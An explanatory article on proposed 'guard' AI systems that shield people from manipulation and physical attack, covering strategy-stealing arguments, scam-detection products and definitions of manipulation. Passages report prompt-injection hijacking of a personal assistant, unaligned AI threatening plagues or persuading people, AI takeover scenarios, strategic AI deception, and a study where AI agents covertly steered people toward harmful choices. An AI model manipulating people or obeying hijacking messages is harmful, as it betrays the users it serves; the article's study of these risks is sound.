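# AI systems that protect people from manipulation and physical attack

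## Why human minds and bodies are a weak point even when AI is aligned

AI systems that protect people from manipulation and physical attack are a proposed safeguard for a world with many capable AI systems, some of them hostile. Such a system, called a guard, might screen a person's messages or watch for new pathogens. The person or group whose interests the guard serves is its principal. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want. It addresses a problem that would remain even if that effort succeeded, because an attacker who cannot corrupt a person's AI can still manipulate or physically attack the person.

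### Where an aligned AI gets its goal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a deliberately narrow definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI is aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares it to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who misunderstands an instruction or misses a side effect can still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives rather than skill. In one of his examples, an assistant who buys apples because they believe H likes them is still aligned, even though H prefers oranges.

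Now suppose a fruit seller talks H into preferring apples. The assistant buys apples, and this time it makes no mistake. An aligned AI's goal refers to a particular person, so anyone who changes that person changes what the AI does. Christiano conceded that "what H wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the field's stock example of an unaligned system, doesn't depend on a person in this way, so nobody can redirect it by talking to its owner.

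### The strategy-stealing assumption

This difference matters most when the two kinds of AI compete. In 2019 Christiano imagined a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gained influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each would end up with as much influence as the AI, giving humans 99% of the total.

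The argument depends on that condition, which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that gains about as much. The name comes from game theory. Christiano pictures an aligned AI searching for plans by the same methods as its rival and finding equally good ones, rather than watching the rival and copying its moves. If a paperclip-maximizing AI would make money in some market, an aligned AI can make money there too, for its principal.

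The influence the humans gain has to be *flexible*, meaning they can decide later how to use the resources and power they acquire. People do not yet know what they want from the far future, so an AI that serves them cannot start building it and can only put them in a position to choose.

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each of *n* players picks an action, and the rules then divide a prize of size 1 among them, with no negative shares. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proved that a coalition of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for any whole number *k* above 1, has a policy that yields at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown facts about the environment are.

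In the proof, the coalition splits into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and every group independently draws its actions from the probability distribution that the opponents use. All *k* groups, including the opponents, are then the same size and play the same way. By symmetry, their expected shares are equal, so the opponents get at most 1/*k*. Setting *k* to 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

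This modest result requires the coalition to know its opponents' policy. Taylor also pointed out that in the real world the right move depends on one's own circumstances, such as location, so copying a policy means adapting the way someone else exploits their situation to fit one's own. She left open how to do that. A commenter added that the guarantee does not rise smoothly with the coalition's size, since in some games a majority just short of two thirds can get no more than half.

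Where people are concerned, though, the bigger gap between Taylor's game and reality is that a player's actions affect only how the prize is divided. Real opponents can also try to kill each other or change what the others are playing for.

Christiano knew the symmetry was imperfect and listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first, and in his view the most important, was a failure to align AI at all. He concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to reason from. Several readers thought the same list showed that it was mostly false. Four of the eleven problems come from what humans are like and would remain even if every AI on the human side were perfectly aligned.

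### Killing the person

Christiano called one of these failures human fragility. An aligned AI may need to keep people alive, both because they want to live and because they need time to work out what to tell it. An AI that cares only about paperclips can exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague, or by wrecking the ecosystems that people depend on. The threat alone may be enough, since the aligned AI needs people to survive and its opponent does not. Humans cannot use the same strategy, because a plague would not harm an AI that has no body.

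Christiano also saw a deeper problem than the bargaining one. "Do what this human wants" is a short description of a goal only while the human is there to consult. If the person were gone, an AI would have to reconstruct their wishes from records and guesswork, and the description would become very long. The paperclip AI does not have this problem, because its whole goal is in its own software.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report on getting AI systems to disclose honestly what they know, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a plan in which an AI keeps people safe, gathers flexible influence on their behalf, and uses that influence once they have figured out what to do with it. The AI therefore does not need to understand much about what people of the distant future will want. One assumption they call critical is that keeping humans safe and relatively happy is relatively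 easy, even while the AI is busy with complicated plans of its own. They do not argue for this assumption, although the plan depends on people being there to decide how the AI's influence is used.

People would still need protection even if AI did all the work. In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he expects biological humans to be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers in the long run, yet he lists the need to protect "the frail biological humans" among the ways good values might lose. He distinguishes between labor, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard provides the labor, the parents provide the values, and the children are what is valued. Human values could therefore stay competitive with AI doing all the labor. In Carlsmith's terms, people would still be among the things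 valued after handing over the labor, and they would also still be the source of the values as long as the AI took its direction from living principals.

Unaligned AI has physical vulnerabilities too. Christiano noted that values implemented in machines rely on complex infrastructure, which may be more or less of a liability than humans' reliance on ecosystems. An unaligned AI needs electricity and working hardware, and as long as human workers supply them, a plague would hurt it too. This only partly offsets the human weakness, because an aligned AI runs on the same kind of hardware, and its side has to defend both the machines and the people.

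### Changing what the person wants

Christiano wrote that if an AI's values amount to "whatever Paul wants", an attacker can interfere with it by changing what Paul wants, without having to kill him. He called this "persuasion as fragility". As in the plague case, the attacker targets the human instead of the AI, which is sound. But here the AI still follows its principal and so works competently for the attacker, rather than being left without guidance as it would be if the principal died.

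The victim may also never find out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that a person looking at themselves 24 hours from now can tell whether they have eaten and whether anyone has shot them, but not necessarily whether a clever talker has persuaded them of something they wouldn't really endorse. Their main example is a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and starts making lots of them. If the viewer's AI judges outcomes by the conclusions the viewer eventually reaches, it will count this as a success and have no reason to warn against the ad. They also mention a more exotic case, a virus that gradually changes a person's long-term values while producing few visible symptoms.

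Such errors can accumulate, because in the same plan each person hands decisions to a slightly later person, usually their own future self, who does the same. Christiano, Cotra and Xu compare this to a bucket brigade and accept that small mistakes at each step could derail the whole process. They regard the risk as unavoidable, since people already live this way. An attacker, however, needs to reach only one person in the sequence, and everyone after that person inherits the result.

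Asymmetric persuasion is a separate failure that doesn't require a hostile AI. It may be easier to persuade people of some values than others. Christiano's example is a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", which people might adopt more readily than a subtle and complicated set of values. People who hold the simple view can then gain influence by spreading it, and people with subtler views cannot do the same. This differs from persuasion as fragility, in which humans are open to influence and a paperclip AI is not, because here everyone is equally open to influence and the difference is in the content of the messages. Christiano credits Wei Dai, a frequent critic in these debates, with pressing the point. Christiano thought asymmetric persuasion was ultimately more important than fragility because it matters before powerful AI exists.

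He was less sure how bad asymmetric persuasion is. People change their minds through argument all the time, and he endorses some of those changes. But if a brute-force search found an argument that could convince someone to maximize complexity, he would not conclude that their conversion was probably fine. Asymmetric persuasion is also hard to guard against, because a filter that caught every lie would not remove the advantage of a simple, sincere and catchy message.

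The remaining failure, which Christiano labelled "other preferences", involves no attack. People care about comfort, company and the present as well as the far future. Suppose the AI with 1% of resources spends everything on long-run influence while the humans spend a tenth of their 99%. The AI then has 1 unit of influence to the humans' 9.9, a share of about 9%, which Christiano rounds to 10%. He considered this a one-time advantage that a majority might recover, for example by taxing savers. He also expected most everyday human wants to be compatible with self-defence, though he was not confident of it. That expectation matters a good deal for the other three failures, because people will not put up with unlimited present hardship to stay safe, as an agent that cares only about the future would.

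### Defences that need no guard

Most of these problems have simple remedies. People could physically isolate themselves from anything dangerous. They could stop talking to one another except in tightly controlled settings that leave little room for manipulation. At the extreme, some could go into cold storage until the danger had passed and someone could revive them. Christiano thought even cold storage could work, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary, and that it almost certainly would not come to that.

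He objected to all three because of the sacrifices they require. He judged physical isolation the most bearable, since people are relatively willing to keep their bodies away from frightening things. Cutting off contact with other people is a far greater sacrifice, and this was his main reason for thinking that persuasion might be a worse problem than plague.

Stopping people from communicating would also make it harder for them to work out what they want, which is the point of keeping them safe. Christiano has argued that people do much of this by talking, as they learn what others know, hear the best case for views they don't hold, and settle conflicts between their wishes. Putting people in cold storage would stop their thinking entirely. Groups that split up to think in safety may find it hard to come back together, because each has reason to suspect that the other turned hostile in the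 meantime.

Isolation may also cause subtler harm, with no adversary involved. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine humans breathing air of slightly the wrong composition, with no obvious ill effects, who go wrong so slowly that an observer cannot tell why. They advise keeping people, and groups of people, in conditions that suit them wherever possible. A life sealed off from strangers and unscripted conversation would be a large departure from those conditions, and nobody knows what it would do to a person's judgment over decades.

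The alternative is to leave people in contact with the world and have AI protect them. In the future Christiano hopes for, people hand competition over to aligned systems, which make money, fight wars if they must and keep people safe, while the people go on talking and changing at a pace they are comfortable with. Such a system might only give warnings, or it might act on a person's behalf, and any resources it uses for defence are unavailable for gaining influence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* says the AI should help protect people even from manipulation they could not recognize before or after the fact. The hope is that an AI as sophisticated as the attacker can also trace the consequences of possible messages and see which of them lead to the outcome the attacker wants. But Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it may be more likely that the AI knows in the abstract that an adversary is at work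 but cannot reason through the adversary's particular options. They consider successful defence in that case plausible but far from certain.

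## What a protective AI does, from advice to acting for a person

Plenty of software already protects people from something, but most of it falls short of being a guard. A guard must sit between a person and a source of harm, serve that person rather than the sender or the platform, and be capable enough to judge what it screens. The familiar kinds of protection each fail at least one of these conditions.

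A social media platform's moderation system works for the platform rather than for any one reader. It can intercept posts and may use very capable models, but it enforces the same rules for everyone, and the platform has commercial interests to protect. It will leave up a legal post that happens to play on one reader's weakness.

The safety filters that AI companies put on their own models check what those models are about to output, so they don't stop a swindler who writes by hand or uses a model without such filters. They also often protect the public from the user, as when a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen. A list of known scam numbers can be installed on the phone of the person it is meant to protect, but it cannot judge a message that nobody has reported yet.

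An ordinary AI assistant is the closest thing to a protective AI today. It usually waits for a question, so it learns of a scam only if the person thinks to ask. That is changing. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models already curate the information people receive, often in place of a search engine, and predicts that future systems will do this with much less human input. An assistant that summarizes someone's inbox is in a position to protect them from manipulation, whether or not anyone designed it to.

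The AI's loyalty is more doubtful. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that today's assistants push people to act against their own interests and work from partial or inaccurate information about them. He proposes keeping a person's data in a separate store under their control, so that they can see what the AI relies on and correct it. The store would have to resist both theft and what he calls write attacks, in which an adversary adds or changes data. Write attacks matter a lot for a protective AI, because an attacker who can change its information about the person can mislead it instead of having to evade it.

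### Five levels of power over what reaches a person

Guards that meet all three conditions can still differ greatly in how much control they have over what reaches a person. The scale below runs from the least control to the most, and it applies to physical threats as well as messages.

| Level | What the guard does | Physical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Lets the input through and adds facts | An air-quality alert |
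| Advise | Lets it through and recommends a response | A recommended software update |
| Filter | Holds it back | A blocked network connection |
| Rewrite | Passes on an altered version | An air purifier |
| Act | Responds in the person's place | Automatic quarantine of an infected computer |

One example can illustrate all five. A retired teacher gets a text meant for someone else and answers politely. She and the stranger get on well and write every day for two months, mostly about gardening and their families. Then the friend says a trading site paid for her new kitchen and offers to show the teacher how it works. This kind of fraud is called romance baiting, or "pig butchering". Almost every message in it would look harmless by itself. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a 2026 post on scam protection for its Android phones, explains that such scams are hard to catch because they rely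 on gradual manipulation and lack the usual warning signs.

A guard that only informs delivers every message. Next to the link to the trading site, it tells the teacher that the site was registered eleven days ago and that the friend's photograph also appears on a dentist's web page in another country. The guard draws no conclusion, but it decides which facts to look up and when to show them, and a selection of true facts can greatly influence what a reader concludes.

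At the advise level, the guard tells her that this looks like an investment scam and that she should ring her bank before sending anything. She still sees the whole conversation and can dismiss the warning. The guard has to decide how likely a scam must be before it warns her, and how early to do so. In the first week the stranger has talked only about tomatoes, so there is little evidence of a scam, but by the ninth week she sees the stranger as a friend and may be less willing to believe the warning.

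If the guard filters the teacher's messages, the link never reaches her, or a notice replaces it. It is hard to decide how much to block. If only the link is missing, the friend will ask whether the teacher got it, and the teacher may look for the site herself. Blocking the friend altogether ends a relationship she values because of a guess. It also matters a good deal whether the guard tells her that it withheld something, since she can ask to see a message only if she knows there was one.

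A guard can go further and rewrite the message, as any tool that summarizes messages does. The friend's message says that she has held a place open until tonight and would be so hurt if the teacher let her down. The guard's version says that the friend wants the teacher to send $5,000 today to a site the friend recommends. This removes the emotional pressure and makes the request plain. But the teacher now depends on the guard's interpretation, and she can't notice what it left out unless she can open the original.

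Finally, the guard may act for the teacher. It might question the friend, refuse the transfer, report the account or break off contact, and she may hear about it only afterwards. At this level the guard controls what she does as well as what she reads. Each level is harder to justify morally than the one before, but a guard can use more than one. A sensible guard might tell her about the photograph and also block the payment.

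People often accept the higher levels more easily when the threat is physical. They don't want to examine each virus before it is blocked, and purifying the air doesn't make them miss a conversation. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes devices at both ends of the scale. Sensors would alert people within hours that they are infected. He also imagines a wearable device that would make protective substances and inject them in real time, without waiting for the wearer to decide.

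### Four designs

In 2021 Wei Dai asked Christiano how people could avoid hostile content without retreating into a bubble of trusted AIs and humans. Christiano expected to ignore most messages from strangers, since there would be far too many to read. He thought attackers usually couldn't force him to see information, much as people today can mostly avoid bullets. When he did consider a message, automated systems would already have looked at it. They would mostly inform him rather than act for him, telling him the message's intended effect so he could respond accordingly or decide not to read it.

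The AI's next step would depend on the attack. Ideally, it would respond to a false claim by explaining the error, and to a threat by helping the person carry out whatever policy they prefer on threats.

Christiano considered filtering the smaller part of the protection. Much of it would come from senders, who would normally put down a deposit or accept legal liability for effects that the reader would judge harmful on reflection. An attacker then loses money even if the guard recognizes the harm only afterward or catches only a small share of attacks. This makes the capability condition easier to meet, because the guard no longer has to be right when a message arrives.

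Suppose a swindler writes to 10,000 strangers and must put down a $1 deposit for each, and guards eventually recognize a fifth of the messages as harmful. The swindler loses $2,000 in deposits on a campaign that used to cost almost nothing. That would end most junk mail. But if a single victim loses $50,000, the swindler still makes $48,000. In general, an attack is profitable when the chance of success times the gain is larger than the chance of losing the deposit times its size. The deposit in this example would have to be $25 per stranger to wipe out the profit, which is a lot to ask of an honest person, even one who gets it back.

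Deposits therefore work best against cheap mass attacks and worst against patient attackers who stand to gain a lot, such as the one who targeted the teacher. Legal liability could cover the larger losses, but only if someone can find the sender and make them pay. Someone also has to rule on what the reader would have judged harmful, and an honest sender could lose money if the ruling is wrong.

Christiano thought the problem was not especially hard in principle, but that it might be too hard for civilization to handle. He compared it to computer security, where some people are much more careful than others. The people who are easiest to manipulate would in some sense stop competing for influence during the transition. He expected many of them to regain influence later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare. This is a large concession, because these people need protection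 most.

Buterin's design puts more weight on who controls the protective AI. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. To defend against superhuman persuasion, he wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. The persuader would then face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". He admits it would be very difficult to get everyone to adopt such tools in a few years, but thinks it may be enough if politicians, civil servants and others who make the crucial decisions have them.

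By the following spring he had built part of this for himself, as he describes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). A language model on his laptop can read his email and his messages on Signal, an encrypted chat service. It can write to him freely, but to anyone else only after he confirms the message. He worries that a malicious incoming message could hijack the model, which could then use his accounts to defraud his contacts. When he tested this by asking for an email that looked like a scam, the model refused the first time and the second time advised him to reconsider. He kept the confirmation step anyway, because future attacks could be more sophisticated.

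For risky actions, he proposes that the human and the model must both agree, with a slow or inconvenient way for the human to override the model. People get distracted or tricked, and models make mistakes or fall for attacks designed for them, but he hopes the two will fail in different ways. Under this rule, the teacher could send the money over her guard's objection, but perhaps only after two days. That delay would hinder a swindler who needs the money tonight, but it would do less against one who has already spent two months on her and can wait two more days.

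Running the guard at home limits its capability. Buterin found his laptop model good at summarizing and other bounded tasks, but far too weak for much of the work he cares about, and he used a commercial model for harder coding. This gap could make a guard less effective, because a swindler can rent a far stronger model than any that fits on the victim's laptop. Buterin's compromise is to keep the local model in charge and have it consult a remote one when necessary, after removing private details. He would also like many groups to maintain open-source scam detectors built on different values, so that people have a real choice.

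In *Design Sketches* (2026), the research organization Forethought imagines "guardian angels", always-on systems that work across a person's email, chat, documents and phone. They monitor the person's own conduct more than incoming messages, looking for signs that the person is tired, rushed, or about to do something risky, unkind or at odds with their stated values. Depending on how serious the problem seems, they may do nothing, show a subtle visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning with their analysis. They can also be set to alert a trusted outsider.

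Guarding actions suits the teacher's case rather well, because the guard can wait until she tries to pay an unfamiliar trading site instead of having to find the one bad message among hundreds of friendly ones in her inbox. If she has agreed beforehand, the guard could also tell her daughter. It would be less useful against advertisements that change what a person values, because they might then stand by every action the guard questioned.

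Forethought thinks every part of this is feasible with current technology, but expects it to be a major software project. Its main practical concern is reliability, since people will switch off a guardian angel that interrupts them for no good reason. It also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate the people they are supposed to help.

The philosopher Seth Lazar considers a more everyday intermediary, the algorithm that picks what people see online. Platforms' recommendation systems need to watch a great many people to infer preferences from their behaviour. *Lecture II* (2024) instead describes an "attention guardian", a language model agent that would ask a person what they want to see and find posts that match by understanding the posts themselves. It would browse on the person's behalf and could serve only their interests, with no need to hold their attention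 or show them advertisements. It would mainly filter, but Lazar would also allow it to be mildly paternalistic if it is open about this.

An attention guardian would do little for the teacher, whose trouble came by private message. It is better suited to countering slower influences, such as a feed that keeps presenting a simple and catchy ideology. A person could tell it that they want to hear the other side. The obstacle to building such agents is commercial. Lazar sees no reason why many competing agents couldn't exist, but he thinks the platforms they might replace are the most likely to build them. He also expects the major platforms to stop outside agents from browsing their sites, so it would be easier to start on open networks such as Mastodon.

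### Guards in use in late 2026

The protective AI systems that people can already get mostly deal with scams, where the maker and the customer largely want the same thing. A phone company gains nothing from swindlers, but one that sells advertising, as Google does, would have less reason to build protection against advertising.

Some of these products work only on request. ScamShield, the Singapore government's app, lets people submit a phone number, a link or a screenshot of a message, and an AI checker tells them whether it looks like a scam. Whoscall's Check feature does much the same. Both give advice, but they see only what the user sends them, so the teacher would have to suspect her friend before either could help.

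Google's Scam Detection warns users of likely scams during phone calls without their having to ask. A model on the phone analyses the conversation as it happens and alerts the user with a sound, a vibration and a notice on the screen. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who wants payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. The feature is at the advise level because the user chooses whether to end the call or dismiss the alert. Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*, warns that it will miss some scams. Users have to turn it on, and it beeps at intervals so that the other party knows it is running. *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, it was available on certain Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in four countries.

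A similar feature in Google's messaging app is available in more than 20 countries, and on some recent phones Google has improved its detection of romance baiting. In October 2026 Google announced a stronger, optional version that sends conversations with unknown senders to larger models in its data centres. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google's assurance that encryption prevents even Google from accessing the content. Unlike Buterin, Google has accepted remote processing in this version in exchange for a more capable system.

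Public figures don't show clearly how well these protections work. Google says its systems block or flag over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that count doesn't show how many were actually malicious. Google also describes an IT professional who stayed on the phone with a caller posing as a bank until a warning made him stop and check his account. This is a single case chosen by Google, but it shows how advice can help someone who already knows about scams by giving him a reason to pause.

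Other products filter texts and calls. Trend Micro's ScamCheck app, for example, automatically blocks scam texts and calls, and also answers questions about suspicious messages. Android blanks out payment screens and login fields while a user is sharing their screen, so a swindler can't see them. During calls with unknown contacts, it also restricts the user's own actions by blocking changes to certain security settings. Both Android measures are fixed rules that involve no judgment about the conversation, so on their own they would not make a phone a guard.

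Message Checker, the Taiwanese app that Buterin cites as an early pilot of his idea, had features at nearly every level when it launched there in 2023. According to mashdigi's *Gogolook launches a new anti-fraud app*, it flagged dangerous links and cryptocurrency addresses, hid notifications that lacked the user's chosen keywords, summarized messages and sent automatic replies. But users wrote the replies in advance, so the app had very little discretion even when it acted for them.

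On the newest Pixel phones in the United States, Google's Call Screen answers unknown callers and asks follow-up questions when they are vague, while the user reads a live transcript and decides whether to pick up. When a caller claims to be from certain partner banks, Android acts without waiting for the user to decide. It checks with the bank's app whether the bank placed the call, and if not, it hangs up and tells the user afterwards.

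Google takes the drastic step of hanging up when the question has a definite answer, such as whether the bank made the call. Another of its features flags callers who pretend to be one of the user's contacts. Google explains that the phones can check this too, provided that both people use its calling app. When the software has to judge what someone is saying, as with the teacher's friend, Google's call detection only advises. The teacher may not get even that advice, because the detection never runs on calls from a person's contacts, and after two months of daily conversation she has very likely saved her friend's number.

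## Telling manipulation from honest persuasion

To protect the retired teacher from her friend, a guard needs a standard for telling manipulation from ordinary friendly talk, and it has to apply that standard before the teacher loses her money. Philosophers disagree about what the standard should be. Christiano has argued that a guard as capable as the attacker could recognize manipulation, and Wei Dai replied by describing a kind of conversation that such a guard might not catch.

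### Method, effect and approval

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any communication that influences someone's beliefs or actions, whether or not it is honest. Manipulation is one form of persuasion, and most attempts to define it start from the method of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) sorts these definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

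Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. Subliminal advertising would fit this definition if it worked. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and many people would call that manipulative too. Joel Rudinow's definition covers both cases because it includes influence that works either by deception or by playing on someone's supposed weakness. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that joining two things with "or" doesn't explain what they have in common. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible. On his account, manipulation has typical features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and being hard to see through, and an influence can have more or fewer of them.

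*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) applies this focus on method to AI. It treats deception as a harm in the process of persuasion, because deception always bypasses a person's rational decision-making. Judging by method suits an AI guard because many manipulative methods, such as making false claims or inventing deadlines, appear in the message itself.

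In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines deception and manipulation by their effects. The standard is what a person would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think the question through. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in those conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something she would, in those conditions, consider worse than what she would otherwise have chosen.

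Suppose a woman thinks a medicine has a 30% chance of helping her, but would settle on 60% if she had all the evidence and a free week to consider it. By Tarsney's definition, a leaflet that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive. A leaflet that raises it to 95% is also deceptive, because she is then off by 35 points instead of 30. One that raises it to 80% overshoots but isn't deceptive, since she is then off by only 20 points. The definition applies whether or not the leaflet is true, because Tarsney wants it to cover misleading truths as well as lies. One such truth is a politician's statement that "some people" may pay higher taxes under a plan that raises everyone's.

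His definition is a version of a wider idea called idealized deliberation, the thinking a person would do under conditions they themselves consider good for reaching conclusions. Christiano also relies on this idea. He considers a message suspect to the extent that it moves someone away from the conclusions they would reach through such thinking.

The difficulty is choosing the conditions. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists idealizations that some philosophers use, including a person with unlimited intelligence, willpower and empathy, but nobody can observe such a person. Carlsmith also argues that people can't forever aim to approximate an ideal self, because they have to create themselves, often in the here and now. If he is right, there may be no settled ideal self that a message could steer someone away from.

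Tarsney keeps his conditions modest for a related reason. He assumes only that the woman sees the records and has time, not that she reasons well or reaches the truth, so researchers could put real people in roughly that position and find out what they conclude. A more demanding standard would require someone to decide what is rational or good. Under such a standard, an AI that aimed at correct beliefs might hide evidence of side effects to convince people, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Even with the modest conditions, Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work, so a guard would have to predict the results.

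Looking only at an AI's effect on people can also miss whether it deceived them deliberately. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) objects that definitions like Tarsney's fail to single out calculated deception, which he considers more dangerous than simpler forms. If one AI invents a fact by mistake and another plants the same falsehood as part of a plan, the reader ends up equally wrong. Berger counts only the second AI as strategically deceptive, because it believes the claim is false, wants the reader to believe it, and acts as it does because it expects this to work. He defines these beliefs and desires by their role in guiding behaviour, which is broad enough that even a thermostat has them in a very limited form.

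A guard should correct both falsehoods, but the planner is the greater threat because it may try something else when the correction succeeds. Manipulation isn't always intentional, though. A sales algorithm may try thousands of variations on a web page, keep whichever sells most, and end up with manipulative designs that nobody planned. Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, would cover this case because it requires only that the influencer disregard whether the influence gives people good reasons.

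A simpler test is to ask people afterwards whether they approve. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, give good reason to distrust the answer. They had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions, about either money or emotional conflicts, with one of three AI agents. One agent tried to help. The other two secretly aimed to steer people to a harmful option, and one of these was also given established psychological tactics to use.

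In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the figure was about 60% with the manipulative agents. The paper reports both 28% and 36% for the helpful agent, but the gap is large either way. Yet 76% to 87% of the people who interacted with a manipulative agent rated it helpful. The psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched, so a guard that looks only for textbook tactics could miss an equally effective attack.

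People's approval would be better evidence of honest persuasion if they first learned how and why someone had chosen the message. That would expose most ordinary tricks, but it would not help the viewer of the paperclip advertisement, who now loves paperclips and might thank the marketer even after hearing the whole story.

Each test misses something, so a guard does better by combining them. The most useful definition of manipulation here seems to be persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, and that they would also reject on reflection.

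### Three awkward cases

A health service sends a smoker a photograph of a cancerous lung with an accurate statement of her risk. She already knew the risk, so the photograph works only through fear. It would count as manipulation if every appeal to feeling that adds no information did, but few people object to graphic warnings about smoking. Condemning only deception would be too lenient, because it would allow a home alarm company to send an equally true and frightening account of a murder to everyone in a town that has had one murder in thirty years.

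The two differ in their effect. If the smoker would decide to quit after a week studying the evidence, the photograph brings her closer to that choice. The murder story sells alarms to people who, after a similar week, would think them a waste of money. Asking the customers later might not reveal this, because someone who has bought an alarm and has not been attacked may well feel the alarm was worth buying.

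Flattery is harder to judge because it can come with a good argument. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a persuader who is manipulative even though she offers a sound argument for a thesis that she thinks an informed and conscientious person would accept. Suppose a fundraiser truthfully tells a retired engineer that few people understand figures as well as he does, then makes a sound case for paying for mosquito nets. The engineer would have made the same choice with full information, so judged by its effect, the flattery was not manipulative. But perhaps he agreed because he was enjoying the compliment. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation includes getting someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The engineer might later approve of the gift and still resent how the fundraiser got it.

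A guard would not help him much by blocking this message. The case matters more for the guard's own behavior. If only effects counted, a guard could flatter and frighten its principal as long as it steered them towards choices they would endorse. Tarsney accepts part of this, since he sees no problem in principle with an AI that leads people to wise choices through intuition instead of deliberation. A rule about methods seems safer for the guard's own messages, because the principal can check whether the guard follows it without trusting the guard's opinion of what they would eventually endorse.

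A religious conversion can change the standards by which the convert judges it. For example, a lonely student joins a congregation over a winter. Its members cook for her, answer her questions honestly and openly hope she will stay. By spring she believes, and thinks her old ambitions were vain. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* begins with a drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, and relates such differences to their beliefs, values, interests and goals. The student has changed in most of these respects, so neither her approval in the spring nor the disapproval she would have expressed in the autumn shows whether the influence was honest.

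Judging by effect has the same problem. Given full information and plenty of time, the student as she was in autumn might reach one conclusion and the student as she was in spring another, so someone has to choose whose conclusion counts. Always choosing the earlier one would count against any deep change of mind. In this case, a guard can learn most from the method of persuasion. It can check whether the members hid who they were or kept her away from her old friends. If they dealt with her openly and did not exploit her loneliness, the combined definition does not count the conversion as manipulation, whatever her parents think.

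### The parity argument

A good fact-checker may be enough to spot a false claim, but an AI guard needs to predict how a message will affect a particular person in order to catch misleading truths and well-aimed emotional appeals. Christiano argued in his 2021 exchange with Dai that this is feasible, because recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing it.

1. **The attacker predicts the effect.** A manipulator sends a particular message because they expect it to work. In the clearest case, an AI writes a thousand messages, predicts the target's response to each, and sends the one with the best chance of success.
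2. **An equally capable defender can make the same prediction.** The guard doesn't have to search through a thousand possibilities. It has one message in front of it and has to work out what the teacher will probably do after reading it. If the swindler can tell that a story about a new kitchen will lead her to invest, so can her guard.
3. **The defender can tell that the teacher would not endorse the reason.** Her daughter might also write a message that predictably leads her to send money, because a boiler has broken. The guard must see that the teacher would stand by the second payment and not the first.
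4. **The defender can use what it knows.** It can warn the teacher, explain an error, hold the message back, or inform whoever rules on the sender's deposit. It can also let the message through and discount its influence on what she says afterwards.

In the third step, the defender needs more information than the attacker does. A swindler who wants money needs to predict what the teacher will do, but not what she would think of it on reflection. The defender needs to predict both, and the second is much harder to observe. This hardly matters for fraud, since almost nobody wants to lose their savings to a stranger. It matters more when the message is about politics or how to live.

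The second step requires the guard to match the manipulator in knowledge as well as skill. A swindler who has bought stolen medical records may know that the teacher's sister is dying. Without this information, even a guard that is very good at prediction could underestimate how much a message that mentions hospitals would affect the teacher.

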